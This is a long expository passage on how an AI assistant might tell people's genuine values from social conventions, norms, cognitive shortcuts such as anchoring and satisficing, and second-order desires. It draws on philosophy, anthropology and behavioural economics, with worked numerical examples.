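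A practice can also depend on neither expectation. Bicchieri gives the example of a very religious person who wears a skullcap as a compact with God, whatever anyone else wears. She also mentions foreign women who must cover their heads in a Muslim country and may not care what the rule stands for. An assistant that saw only their headscarves could not tell them from women who would wear one anywhere.

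People follow real practices from a mix of these motives. Lewis expected conventions to become norms, since people who depend on each other's conformity will resent anyone who deviates. An assistant that asks what a person would want if everyone else switched to a different practice should therefore specify that the others would now disapprove of the old practice instead of the new one.

### When the test works and when it fails

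For driving, the test usually gives a clear result, because most people would want to switch to the other side of the road if everyone else did. Table manners are similar. A host who puts the fork on the left would put it on the right if everybody did, but would want guests to feel welcome under any rule about forks. An assistant laying the table abroad should therefore follow the local rule and still aim to make guests welcome.

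Funeral rites are harder to classify. If a community that had always buried its dead turned to cremation, some mourners would follow because they only wanted a farewell their neighbours would recognise. Others would still choose burial because they believe the body should return to the earth. The test correctly classifies burial as a default for the first group and a value for the second.

The test fails for a mourner whose family has gathered for burials in the same churchyard for two hundred years, among neighbours who know the same hymns. Once the neighbours stop coming, this mourner may well choose cremation too. The test would then count burial as something they could give up without loss, although they have lost a shared rite they cared about. The assistant also needs to ask whether they would be sorry that the custom had changed.

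Dietary law can reverse the pattern Lewis describes. A believer who avoids pork because God forbids it would keep avoiding it even if everyone else stopped. Someone without that belief might avoid it to eat with their family, and stop if the family did. But they might also become stricter as others lapsed, because they didn't want to be the one who let the tradition die.

The philosopher Andrei Marmor, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that some conventions define a practice instead of solving a coordination problem. The rules of chess are an example. Any one of them could have been different, but someone who loves chess loves the game those rules define, and would not be satisfied with draughts even if everyone else switched to it.

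The test also assumes that people can imagine an alternative. Tyler Burge described an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. The language is as arbitrary as any other, but its speakers could make little sense of the question of what they would want if everyone switched to another.

### Sweden changes sides

Sweden held a referendum in 1955 that came close to the test. Swedes drove on the left, while their neighbours on the continent drove on the right. According to Svanström (1963), 82.9% voted to stay on the left and 15.5% to move to the right. Svanström, a member of parliament, later objected that the government should not proceed without asking the people again. Parliament approved the change in May 1963 by almost six to one, and Sweden switched on 3 September 1967. Baldwin, in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, reports that in a poll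 nearly two months later, 57% favoured the change and 20% opposed it.

The referendum result is better explained if Swedes were voting on the switch itself as well as on which side of the road they preferred. If the vote had measured only how much they valued driving on the left, most of them should have been unhappy in 1967. Popular Science describes a campaign full of warnings about wasted money and a bloodbath on the roads. Baldwin allows that the poll may show only acceptance of the inevitable, and the voters and the people polled were not the same group. But resignation explains an absence of protest better than it explains a majority in favour.

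In Sweden, too, one side of the road was better than the other. Traffic kept left, but most Swedish cars also had the steering wheel on the left, so drivers sat next to the kerb and had a poor view for overtaking. The economist Felix Rösel, whom Popular Science interviewed, estimates that an earlier switch would have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966. A convention can therefore persist even when another would serve everyone better, because nobody gains by changing alone.

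Much of the cost of leaving the convention was real, whereas people who stay with a pension default behave as though leaving has some costs that it doesn't. Baldwin puts the cost of the switch at over 600 million kronor, against an estimate of 16 million for a switch in 1943. Neither figure allows for inflation, but waiting had clearly made the change more expensive. The old habit also outlasted the convention. A survey found that the average driver had slipped back to the left at least once. To learn whether people value a convention, an assistant should ask separately about life after the switch and about the cost of switching.

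### Knowledge that nobody can state

Even if people would gladly switch to another practice, the current one may benefit them in ways they don't know about. Anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) gives an example. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash bitter manioc, a root that can release cyanide. They boil the liquid, but leave the solid parts for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but not chronic poisoning, which takes years to appear. A cook who skipped the long steps would save time and notice no harm for years.

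The cooks might honestly say, if asked, that they wouldn't mind if everyone changed to a quicker method. They don't value the grating for its own sake. But an assistant that acted on their answer would slowly poison them, because the current method protects their health in a way they can't see.

This is a good reason for an assistant to find out what a custom does before suggesting a shortcut. It is a weaker reason for leaving customs alone in general, because one striking case does not show how many of them contain useful knowledge, and the same argument would also justify keeping harmful customs. Caution is most justified when a custom is old, nobody has studied it, and the harm from dropping it would appear slowly.

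### Arbitrary rules that make other rules easier to trust

Rules that do nothing useful in themselves may still help the group that follows them. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule "silly" if one person's compliance brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. They stress that such rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

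One example comes from an ethnography of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part, and keep the arrows warm. On nine trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, shooting most of their game with a shotgun. An AI system that learned arrow-making from them might keep only the steps that make an arrow fly. But the villagers mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and treat his arrows as a sign that he is losing his Awá identity.

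Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a simulation to study why a group would keep such rules. Each group has 100 members, some of whom always punish rule-breaking while the rest never do. In each interaction, one member is the potential victim and another is a bystander. An outsider obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses anything. Members can leave at any time and receive 0, so ignoring other losses, they are better off staying only if more than half of the members are punishers.

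Members don't know what share of bystanders will punish, so they have to learn it from the bystanders they meet. Interactions under silly rules happen in addition to the important ones, so if nine interactions in ten are silly, a member sees about ten bystanders for every time they risk a loss. The drawback is that punishers give up a little in every interaction to signal that they will punish.

Silly rules only did harm in a settled group, where members began as confident as if they had already watched 50 bystanders, 30 of them punishers, and so had little left to learn. As signalling became more burdensome, groups with more silly rules shrank and collapsed more often.

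The result changed when the researchers made members less certain about the share of punishers. The true share was still 60%, but members began as if they had watched only two bystanders. Meeting one non-punisher lowered their estimate from 60% to 40%, compared with 59% for members of a settled group. When signalling was only a small burden, about three-quarters of the groups in which nine in ten interactions were silly survived 250 important interactions per member, and these survivors averaged 50 members. The surviving groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised. When the true share fell to 40%, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules also broke up faster.

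The result depends on assuming that anyone who punishes silly violations also punishes serious ones. If neighbours who complain about clothes ignore theft, watching them enforce the dress code gives no useful information. The simulation also leaves out the burden of obeying, because the rule-breakers are outsiders whose payoffs don't count. That simplification is more reasonable for a rule about feathers than for one that keeps some members at home.

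*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) tests the idea on agents that learn by trial and error, starting with no concept of a rule and no built-in wish to comply. Silly rules helped them learn to enforce and comply with rules more reliably. The effect therefore depends less on assuming fixed types of people, though the result is still about artificial agents.

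Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that if obeying every rule becomes too burdensome, an AI system should keep the important rules and compromise on the silly ones. They leave open whether large numbers of machines that ignore silly rules would make it harder for people to judge how well their group enforces the important ones.

### Customs that most members privately reject

A group can also enforce a rule that hardly anyone in it supports. Suppose following a custom leaves each member worse off by 2 units, but each expects that the others' disapproval would leave them worse off by 5 if they dropped it. Everyone then follows the custom. If nobody would actually disapprove, they would all be better off by 2 without it, but no one finds out because everyone sees the others following it. Psychologists call this mistake about other people's opinions *pluralistic ignorance*.

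The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites a case from Dawes (1972) in which all the landlords interviewed said they would rent a flat to an unmarried couple, but estimated that only half of other landlords would. Some may have answered to look tolerant, in which case their guess about others could be closer to the truth about themselves. Even so, an assistant that screened tenants by what landlords think other landlords would accept would turn away unmarried couples for landlords who say they would accept them.

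Such gaps matter because people often act on what they think their group believes. Bicchieri notes that people's beliefs about what their group approves of predict their behaviour more reliably than their own opinions do. Following a norm is therefore better evidence of the disapproval a person expects than of what they value. Asking what they would want if everyone else changed their behaviour and stopped disapproving can reveal the difference, but only if they can answer in private.

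A pointless rule that everyone enforces might be a useful signal, as the case for silly rules holds, or it might be a product of pluralistic ignorance, a burden that nobody wants but each person thinks the others support. It is reasonable for an assistant to try harder to find out which it is when the rule is harder on the people who obey it. If using dark feathers is almost no trouble for an arrow-maker, the assistant can follow the custom without knowing. When a custom keeps people from marrying or working as they wish, the assistant should find out what they privately think of it.

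### What language models learn about a culture

A language model learns about customs mostly from text, in which people describe what their group does far more often than what they would want if the group changed. Further training on human feedback doesn't show what they would want either, according to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*. Raters choose the better of two answers without giving reasons, and the method treats deep moral commitments and surface preferences alike. A rater who picks the answer with a formal greeting may care about courtesy or only be used to formal greetings.

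Tests of whether models reflect a culture's values can be unreliable. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports that Khan and colleagues (2025) examined survey-based methods and found that three of their assumptions failed. Results were unstable, agreement with a culture on some questions did not predict agreement on others, and researchers could not reliably steer a model towards a particular culture's outlook. A model's apparent agreement with a culture may therefore depend partly on how researchers ask the questions. Li favours having the people affected work out norms for each setting, which would reduce reliance on a model's guesses about their values.

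*Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 made-up norms, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble", so a model that follows them must have learned them from the community and not from its training text. This is a clean way to study whether a model can pick up what a group enforces. But a model can follow an invented norm without working out whether anyone cares about it, so success would not show that the model can tell a custom from a value.

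A direct test would need separate measurements of people's private opinions of a practice, their behaviour, and their beliefs about each other. The landlord interviews are a small example of such data.

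## Cognitive shortcuts

A traveller who needs a hotel for one night may read down a list of two hundred and book the first that looks good enough. This is a *shortcut*, which psychologists call a heuristic, a rule for reaching an answer without using all the available information. Herbert Simon described this one, *satisficing*, in the 1950s. If the traveller would rate the booked hotel 83 out of 100 and another further down the list 97, an assistant that inferred values directly from the booking would conclude that they prefer the worse hotel.

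### The best use of limited thought

In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) argue that many apparent errors come from people making good use of limited time and attention. They define the best shortcut as the rule, among those a human brain can carry out, whose expected benefit most exceeds the expected value of the time and effort it takes. Effort spent on one decision is not available for the next, so a rule that gives slightly worse answers much faster can be the best one. People rarely have to work out which rule to use, because they have usually already evolved or learned one that works well enough.

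Suppose the hotels' ratings are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the traveller can learn each one only by reading a page, which takes effort worth 2 points. If the best hotel so far is rated t, the next one is better with probability (100 − t)/100, and when it is better, it is better by (100 − t)/2 on average. The expected gain from reading another page is therefore (100 − t)²/200, which equals 2 when t = 80, so the best rule is to book the first hotel rated at least 80. On average, the traveller reads five pages and gets a hotel rated 90, or 80 after subtracting the effort. Reading all two hundred pages would turn up a hotel rated about 99.5, but would take effort worth 400 points.

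Real people come fairly close to this standard. In planning research that Lieder and Griffiths describe, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, though their steps matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time. However, researchers often estimate how much time and effort thinking takes from the same behaviour they want to explain, and a convenient enough estimate can make almost any mistake look sensible under the theory. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge this danger and recommend measuring limits such as memory and processing speed separately.

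### Serving the goal behind a shortcut

Even the best shortcut isn't necessarily a value. The traveller's threshold of 80 depends on how tiring it is to read a page. If each page took effort worth only half a point, the best threshold would be 90, even though the traveller still cared about the same things. An assistant that can read all two hundred pages in a second should book the hotel rated 99.5. If it copied the traveller's rule, it would give up nearly ten points to save effort that nobody has to make.

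The assistant has to know what the rule is for to do better than the rule. The traveller may go by other guests' ratings, which are themselves a shortcut for finding somewhere quiet, and an assistant that maximised ratings might book a popular hotel above a nightclub. A rule can also have several purposes. Someone who always buys bread at the nearest bakery saves time but may also enjoy talking to the baker, which home delivery would not provide. The assistant can learn more from occasions when the rule and its supposed goal lead to different choices. If the traveller hears about the nightclub and cancels, quiet evidently matters more to them than ratings.

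More computing power doesn't always help with a decision. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, gives the example of finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns. With 61 towns, there are more possible routes than atoms in the universe, so no computer can compare them all. In other decisions, such as whether to launch a new product, nobody can even list everything that might happen. Gigerenzer argues that simple rules are indispensable in such cases, and that some of them do better than elaborate calculation. If he is right, an assistant advising someone on a career might do best to use a rule of thumb. But it would use the rule because it works, and should drop it if it finds a better one.

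### The pull of an irrelevant number

Some shortcuts let irrelevant information affect an answer. People often start from a number they have just heard, called an anchor, and adjust it too little. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins (2025) suggests asking half an audience whether Elvis died before or after age 45, and the other half the same question about 75. When both halves then estimate his age at death, those who heard 45 tend to give lower answers.

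Armstrong, whose work with Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors, uses anchoring to ask what else an observer could go by. In two posts from 2018 that share the title *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, he imagines a person who sees a random number n between 0 and 99 and then says how much they would pay for something, such as a box of chocolates. The person's answer is

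price = ¾·V + ¼·n

where V is a valuation that doesn't depend on the number. If V is $20, the person offers $35 after seeing 80 and $17 after seeing 8.

Someone who started at n and twice halved the distance to V would follow this formula exactly, and stopping there could be the best use of their effort. Suppose that each dollar of error leaves them 10 cents worse off on average and each halving takes effort worth $1. Starting from $80, the second halving brings the price from $50 to $35 and is worth $1.50. A third would bring it to $27.50 and be worth only 75 cents, less than the effort it takes. Lieder and Griffiths report that many anchoring effects fit people who stop adjusting at about the right point. But an assistant buying the chocolates has no reason to pay $35 if adjusting the price takes it no effort.

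The effect would not average out over many trials, as noise would. Random numbers between 0 and 99 average 49.5, so the person's offers would average about $27.40 rather than $20. *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise* argues more generally that an observer has to explain such structured errors quite differently from random ones.

The formula also doesn't identify the number's influence as an error. In *Anchoring vs taste*, a post from 2019, someone watches a film scene and then offers either £1 or £3 for a bar of chocolate. In one version, the offer depends on whether a wheel in the film lands on £0.01 or £100. In the other, it depends on whether the film shows that the bar contains nuts. The changes in price are identical, yet almost everyone would call the first a bias and the second a taste. *Three anchorings* adds a harder case, in which people pay less because the seller is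 rude. Rudeness doesn't change the chocolate, but many people would consider it a fair reason to pay less.

One way to distinguish these cases is to look at how the influence works. In the first of the 2018 posts, Armstrong supposes that the person averages their need for the chocolates, their feelings on seeing them, and a comparison with similar things. A random number has no bearing on need or on what similar chocolates are worth, so he counts its influence on either as error. If the number acted through the person's feelings, as a scream might, one could argue that it was part of what they valued.

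The second *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* post considers how people model themselves. To plan ahead, the person predicts their own future choices without accounting for the number, so they expect to offer $20 whatever they see beforehand. The prediction is wrong about what they will do, but Armstrong suggests treating it as a correct account of what they value. He then lets the person sometimes realise that the number will sway them. Whenever they do, they stop their future self from seeing it. Otherwise, they do nothing.

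Armstrong takes this as good grounds for calling anchoring a bias. The person already has a view of which parts of their behaviour express their values and which interfere with them, and the assistant can adopt that view instead of imposing its own. He proposes defining a person's reward as the reward they model themselves as having. This definition is still a normative assumption, but there is a reason for it besides its giving the expected answer about anchoring.

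The person in Armstrong's example covers up the number, which is much better evidence that they don't value its influence than leaving it out of a prediction would be. A diner might forget about background music when predicting how much they will enjoy a meal, but still value the music, and would ask for more of it once aware of its effect.

Readers of the post raised the problem that people's models of themselves change. A philosopher who takes heroin might keep changing their mind about whether they truly want what it gives them, even if the experience stays the same. Introspection, a new argument or a brain scan could sway them, and they would never know whether they had finished thinking. An AI system could continue the inquiry for them, but it might never settle on an answer, and for some drives there may be no fact about whether they are values or biases. Armstrong agrees that the question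 is indeterminate in principle, but thinks people can make good judgements in practice. His view is convincing for anchoring, since hardly anyone concludes on reflection that they want to pay a price close to a random number. It is less convincing for heroin or the rude seller.

Armstrong accepts that his approach depends on the agent being human. *Anchoring vs taste* describes an agent that behaves the same way but considers the wheel relevant to the chocolate's worth and the nuts irrelevant. For this agent, the wheel would be a matter of taste and the nuts a source of bias. *Humans interpreting humans* replies that people understand themselves and each other in very similar ways, so an AI can use that shared understanding to interpret them. This works where people agree, but they disagree about the rude seller.

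An assistant also has to learn a person's self-model, and asking may distort it. *What have I just done?* reports that anchors affected people's judgements of their own recent behaviour as much as their judgements of other people's. Asking "Did you spend more or less than $80 on chocolates last month?" would supply an anchor, so the assistant would do better to ask how much they spent.

There may be no exact V to recover. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* describes 11 experiments with 3,552 adults, in which anchors had more influence on estimates of larger quantities, including the most people would pay for hotels and donuts. The proposed explanation is that people find a wider range of answers plausible when quantities are large. If someone feels only that the chocolates are worth between $15 and $25, an assistant that removes the anchor's effect is left with a range. The size of the effect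 on prices is also uncertain. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) notes that earlier studies of what people will pay gave inconsistent results, although anchoring is robust in classic estimation tasks.

### Losses and regret

Anchoring is easy to classify because nobody would mind losing the number's influence on their judgment. A shortcut is harder to classify when it protects the person from a feeling.

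Suppose someone refuses a bet on a fair coin that pays $2,000 for heads and costs $1,000 for tails, even though it gains $500 on average. One possible explanation is *loss aversion*, which means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. If they weigh losses 2.5 times as heavily as gains, the bet is worth ½·2,000 − ½·2,500 = −250 to them.

Refusing is right if losing $1,000 would hurt that much. But they may be overestimating how bad they would feel, and might mind the loss no more than they would enjoy winning the same amount. If ρ is the share of the extra weight they give to losses that matches how they would actually feel, the bet is worth 500 − 750·ρ, so they should take it if ρ is less than two-thirds. As with pension defaults, we can't infer ρ from their choice. They may also need the $1,000 for rent, in which case refusing has nothing to do with loss aversion.

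Fear of regret raises the same problem. A man whose assistant buys his lottery tickets has played the same numbers for twenty years and refuses to change them. He may think they are due to win, a miscalculation the assistant can correct. Or he may know that all numbers have the same chance, but also that he would regret dropping his old ones if they came up the following week. In that case the assistant should keep buying the old numbers, since they are no less likely to win and spare him the worry.

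An assistant could settle such cases by assuming that the regret people express afterwards shows what they value. Suppose the person who refused the coin bet had thought about it calmly and understood the odds. A friend later talks them into a similar bet and they lose $1,000, but a week afterwards they say they don't mind and wish they had taken more bets like it. On the assistant's assumption, their loss aversion was a miscalculation, and the assistant should suggest such bets. But everything the person did and said also fits the assumption that calm, informed choices show what people value. In that case, avoiding losses was a value, and their later attitude shows only that people get used to things.

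Assuming that regret is informative still leaves some uncertainty about what a person values. Suppose someone is given a teapot or a camera at random, and says they are pleased with the teapot but would have been disappointed with the camera. If their regret is informative, they value the teapot more, but they could still be an incompetent liar who meant to hide their liking for it. An observer can make that explanation less plausible by checking whether the person also tries to get the teapot when they can influence the outcome. Context also matters, since people often tell a grandmother that they love her present even when they don't. The assistant could ask whether they meant it, but would then need another assumption about when to believe the answer.

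The assistant also shouldn't make reducing regret its only aim, because it could do that by hiding how the alternatives would have turned out. But withholding some details could help if the person agrees to it. Gigerenzer cites an argument by the psychologist Lola Lopes that someone might sensibly refuse the coin bet once but accept a hundred rounds of it. Over a hundred rounds, the chance of losing money overall is less than 1 in 2,000. A person who finds it painful to see each loss could ask the assistant to place the bets and report only the total.

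### Sensible rules that look like biases

Researchers may also be wrong that a pattern is a bias. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer (2018) argues that they tend to find systematic errors where there is only random error or no verifiable error. They usually define a bias as a gap between people's judgements and some standard, such as a rule of logic or statistics. They then blame the person for the gap, although the standard may not suit the situation. Gigerenzer also quotes a review by Gal and Rucker that found no support for the claim that losses generally have more impact than gains.

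*The rationality wars* uses the example of framing, where people respond differently to two descriptions of the same facts. A patient may be more willing to have an operation if the surgeon says that 90% of patients survive than if the surgeon says that 10% die. This can be reasonable even though the facts are the same, because speakers choose their words for a reason, and the patient may have correctly inferred that the surgeon recommends the operation. Numbers are often informative too. A price on a shelf is usually evidence of what the goods are worth, unlike a number spun on a wheel in an experiment.

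Gigerenzer adds that there is little evidence of these supposed biases harming people. He and his colleagues searched more than a hundred studies of people with circular preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In theory, such people would keep paying to swap each option for the one they prefer, but the search found no case of anyone losing money this way. He concedes that a lack of evidence for harm is not evidence that there is none.

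Kahneman and Tversky, whose research inspired much of the work on biases, replied in 1996. By Gigerenzer's account, they defended their standards, called his refusal to apply them to everyone "normative agnosticism", and insisted that people's judgements were at fault. The philosophers Samuels, Stich and Bishop thought the two sides mostly differed over whether to emphasise the strengths or the weaknesses of human reasoning. Gigerenzer rejects this because he thinks the dispute is about what counts as good reasoning.

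His objection is a good reason for an assistant not to correct people simply because they break a textbook rule. It applies less to anchoring in Armstrong's example, where the person knows the number is random and covers it up. Lieder and Griffiths propose calling something a bias only if it makes poor use of a person's limited resources. By that definition the traveller's hotel rule is not a bias, but the assistant still shouldn't copy it, so a shortcut can be rational without being a value.

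In *What are biases anyway* (2021), Armstrong warns against a circular definition. Many accounts define a person's true preferences as what remains once their biases are removed, so they cannot also define biases as departures from those preferences. An assistant therefore needs independent evidence of whether a shortcut is a bias, such as the person covering a number so it won't influence them, or changing their choice after someone explains the effect.

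## Second-order desires

Someone who covers up a random number before naming a price doesn't want it to influence them. People can feel the same way about their own desires, as when a smoker wishes they didn't crave cigarettes. An assistant could use these attitudes to separate values from defaults, serving the desires people want to act on and discounting those they would rather not have. The idea is attractive because the standard comes from the person rather than the assistant's designers.

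### Frankfurt's account

Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gave the classic account of second-order desires. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A person's *will* is whichever first-order desire moves them to act. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have or lack a first-order desire, and a *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will.

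Frankfurt illustrates the difference between a second-order desire and a second-order volition with a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to know how their craving feels. The doctor wants to desire the drug but not to take it, and might sensibly lock it away before the desire arrives. The doctor has the second-order desire without the volition, so an assistant that fetched the drug would have misunderstood what the doctor wants.

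Frankfurt then describes three addicts with the same physical condition and the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and has a second-order volition to act on the desire to refrain. He fights the craving but always loses. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade. The third addict is a *wanton*, Frankfurt's term for someone with no second-order volitions. He may plan carefully how to get the drug, and may have a conflicting desire to avoid it, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt counts all nonhuman animals and very young children as wantons, and thinks adults act wantonly some of the time.

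All three addicts take the drug, so an assistant could not tell them apart by their drug use alone. The account suggests that a tendency is a value if the person wants to be moved by the desire behind it. Drug use is then a value for the willing addict but not for the unwilling one.

Frankfurt was explaining free will and what makes someone a person, not proposing this criterion. He warns in a footnote that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought. But Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, note that some philosophers expect that an account of which desires are a person's own will explain what it is to value something.

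### Ranking one's own preferences

Richard Jeffrey formalized the idea in *Preferences among Preferences* (1974). Having a preference is itself a fact about the world, so people can have preferences about their own preferences as well as about their actions. A smoker may prefer smoking to abstaining and also prefer to be someone who prefers abstaining. These preferences don't contradict each other, because the first compares actions and the second compares preferences.

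Suppose Nadia and Paul both crave a cigarette every evening, and both smoke. They value the four possible kinds of evening as follows:

| Evening | Value to Nadia | Value to Paul |
|---|---|---|
| No craving, no cigarette | 10 | 10 |
| Craving and a cigarette | 6 | 3 |
| Craving but no cigarette | 3 | 6 |
| No craving, but a cigarette anyway | 0 | 0 |

Nadia and Paul would probably both tell a survey that they want to quit, since each ranks an evening without the craving highest. Nadia, like Jeffrey's smoker, would like to lose the craving but would rather smoke while she has it. Paul is closer to Frankfurt's unwilling addict, because he wants his desire to abstain to determine what he does even while the craving lasts. If the assistant hides the cigarettes, Paul's evening improves from 3 to 6 and Nadia's gets worse by the same amount.

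A treatment that removed the craving would help both Nadia and Paul. Suppose it requires them to quit smoking at once and works with probability p. For Nadia, trying it is worth 10p + 3(1 − p), which exceeds her current 6 only if p is above 3/7, or about 43%. For Paul, trying it is better than smoking even if it never works. So when someone wants to be rid of a desire, that is a reason to help them change it, but not always a reason to frustrate it in the meantime.

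Amartya Sen proposed a more general version, the *meta-ranking*, in which a person ranks whole orderings of preferences. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes a 1977 passage in which Sen complains that economists expect a single ordering to describe a person's choices, interests, welfare and idea of what should be done. A meta-ranking can also express degrees. A meat eater might most like to have a vegetarian's tastes and, failing that, the tastes of someone who eats fish but no other meat. If the assistant can't help them enjoy vegetarian food, it could still help them learn to cook fish.

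### Why the higher desire should win

The criterion assumes that second-order desires have more authority than first-order ones. Watson asks why they should in *Free Agency* (1975). He argues that second-order volitions are themselves desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders". Suppose a dieter wants cake with strength 5, wants to refuse it with strength 3, and has a second-order desire of strength 1 for the refusal to win. If the second-order desire is just one more desire, the cake wins by 5 to 4. To side with the diet, the assistant has to give the second-order desire extra weight, and being about another desire doesn't explain why it deserves that weight.

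If the dieter's second-order desire gets its authority from a third-order desire to be guided by it, that third-order desire needs authority too, and so on without end. Watson makes the point by asking whether someone could be a wanton about their own second-order desires, having them but not caring whether they act on them.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He argues that someone who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on their work has made a decisive commitment, and can properly insist that no further question arises. Watson replies that this either stops the regress arbitrarily or shows that the commitment, rather than the second-order desire, gives the first desire its authority. He adds that people can commit themselves directly to a course of action without a desire about a desire. This objection seems right, and it damages the criterion, because an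 assistant could correctly identify someone's second-order desires and still not know whether to follow them.

Scanlon notes that Frankfurt, in his later articles, asks much the same question about the relation between a person's higher-order attitudes that he first asked about addicts' cravings. Frankfurt answers that the person must be *wholehearted*, with no unresolved conflict about what they want to be moved by. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), he explains this as *satisfaction*, which means having no tendency to try to change one's condition. This ends the regress because satisfaction is the absence of restlessness, not another desire that needs approval.

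But people can also stop trying to change because they are exhausted or resigned. Frankfurt therefore adds that the lack of restlessness must come from the person's appreciation of their own state. An assistant can easily see that someone has gone years without trying to change, but not whether they are content or have given up.

### Huckleberry Finn

A lecturer at Pomona College asks students to think of someone who would be freer acting on a first-order desire than on a second-order one. A well-known candidate is Huckleberry Finn, whom Nomy Arpaly discusses in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that this is theft from Jim's owner, and he sets out to turn Jim in. When he meets two men hunting for runaways, he can't do it, and he lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he is ashamed of what he sees as his weakness.

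Huck wants to be moved by his conscience, which tells him to turn Jim in, so the criterion makes his loyalty to Jim a default rather than a value. An assistant that applied it would help Huck hand Jim over. Arpaly argues that Huck's reluctance is a response to something that really matters, Jim's humanity, even though Huck could not say so and believes the opposite. On her reading, his reluctance shows what he cares about better than his opinion of that reluctance does.

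Huck's example is persuasive partly because modern readers agree with his impulse. Experimental philosophers have found that people tend to see a desire someone rejects as part of that person's true self when they think the desire is good, and as foreign to it when they think the desire is bad. A man might believe in treating everybody equally, feel hostile when a foreign family moves in next door, and wish he didn't. Like Huck, he rejects his own impulse, but few people would say the hostility shows what he really cares about.

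Huck's case therefore refutes the rule that second-order desires always win, but it doesn't show that first-order desires always should. Arpaly can distinguish Huck from the hostile neighbour by asking whether each impulse responds to good reasons. But then somebody has to judge which reasons are good, so the standard no longer comes from the person, which was the criterion's main attraction.

### Absorbed shame

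A second-order desire can itself be a default. Suppose a man grows up in a community that condemns homosexuality. He is attracted to men and wishes he weren't, because he has heard since childhood that such desires are disgusting. The wish is an automatic reaction that he never chose. Yet a criterion based on second-order desires would have the assistant discount his attraction and help him suppress it. As a result, he could miss out on the relationships he would most have valued.

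Shame about class or the body can also make people wish they didn't have ordinary desires. A student from a working-class family might wish they didn't enjoy their parents' food and television. Someone ashamed of their body might eat a normal lunch and wish they had no appetite.

Watson gives the example of a person who feels guilty at the thought of moving away from their family only because of how they grew up, not because they judge that they ought to stay. Such aversions can resemble values, since people express them in words like "wicked" and feel guilty when they act against them. Watson concludes that wanting something because of one's upbringing is not the same as valuing it.

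Second-order desires can be ambiguous in the same way as the tea drinker's mornings. If the ashamed man nearly always says he wishes he were different, he may really want to be, or he may say so because of his upbringing even though, on balance, he would rather stay as he is.

An assistant can look for signs that a wish is absorbed from other people. It could ask whether the man would still want to be different if his family and neighbours had no objection. It could also ask what he would lose by changing, a question suggested by Watson's comparison of two men who avoid sex. One has chosen celibacy as the more fulfilling life and can say what he gives up by it. The other thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no loss in avoiding sex. Being able to name the loss is some evidence that a person has weighed it. Neither question is reliable, though. Someone who has fully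 absorbed the shame may say he would want to be different whatever the neighbours thought, and a devout person may sincerely see no loss in giving up something they believe to be evil.

### Tendencies without a second-order desire

People have no second-order desires about many of their habits. Most tea drinkers, for example, have never wondered whether they want to be moved by a desire for tea. If the assistant treats every such tendency as a default, it will also discount a father's affection for his children if he has never reflected on it. But treating them all as values would mean once again preserving whatever people happen to do.

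Some tendencies don't have a first-order desire behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on the simplest behavioural theory of desire, a woman who stutters desires to stutter, because she is disposed to act that way. Many philosophers therefore require more for a desire, such as a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring about the desired outcome. Someone who always puts the left shoe on first may have no such desire, so it would make little sense to ask whether they approve of having it.

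The assistant could ask people whether they want to have a desire they had never thought about, but they may make up their answers on the spot, and the answers wouldn't show that they already had a second-order desire. It could instead go by what people *would* want to desire if they thought about it properly, as the philosopher David Lewis did when he defined values through ideal conditions. This gives an answer even when people have no existing second-order desire, but the answer then depends largely on which conditions are chosen.

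### Judgements and policies

Watson and Michael Bratman both offer alternatives that don't depend on the order of a desire. Watson distinguishes a person's *motivational system*, everything that moves them to act, from their *valuational system*, whatever leads them to judge what is best to do, all things considered. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in it. For Watson, a person's values are the aims and principles they would describe as part of a good life when calm and not deceiving themselves.

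Second-order desires often seem authoritative because they follow from a prior judgement about what to do. Someone who judges that they should stop smoking has the same reasons to stop as to want not to be moved by the desire to smoke.

Watson's account also allows that people can value an appetite. People eat for nourishment, but most would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules ended their hunger for good. Nadia, by contrast, would be glad to lose her craving for cigarettes. Before removing the need for some activity, an assistant could usefully ask whether the person would miss wanting to do it.

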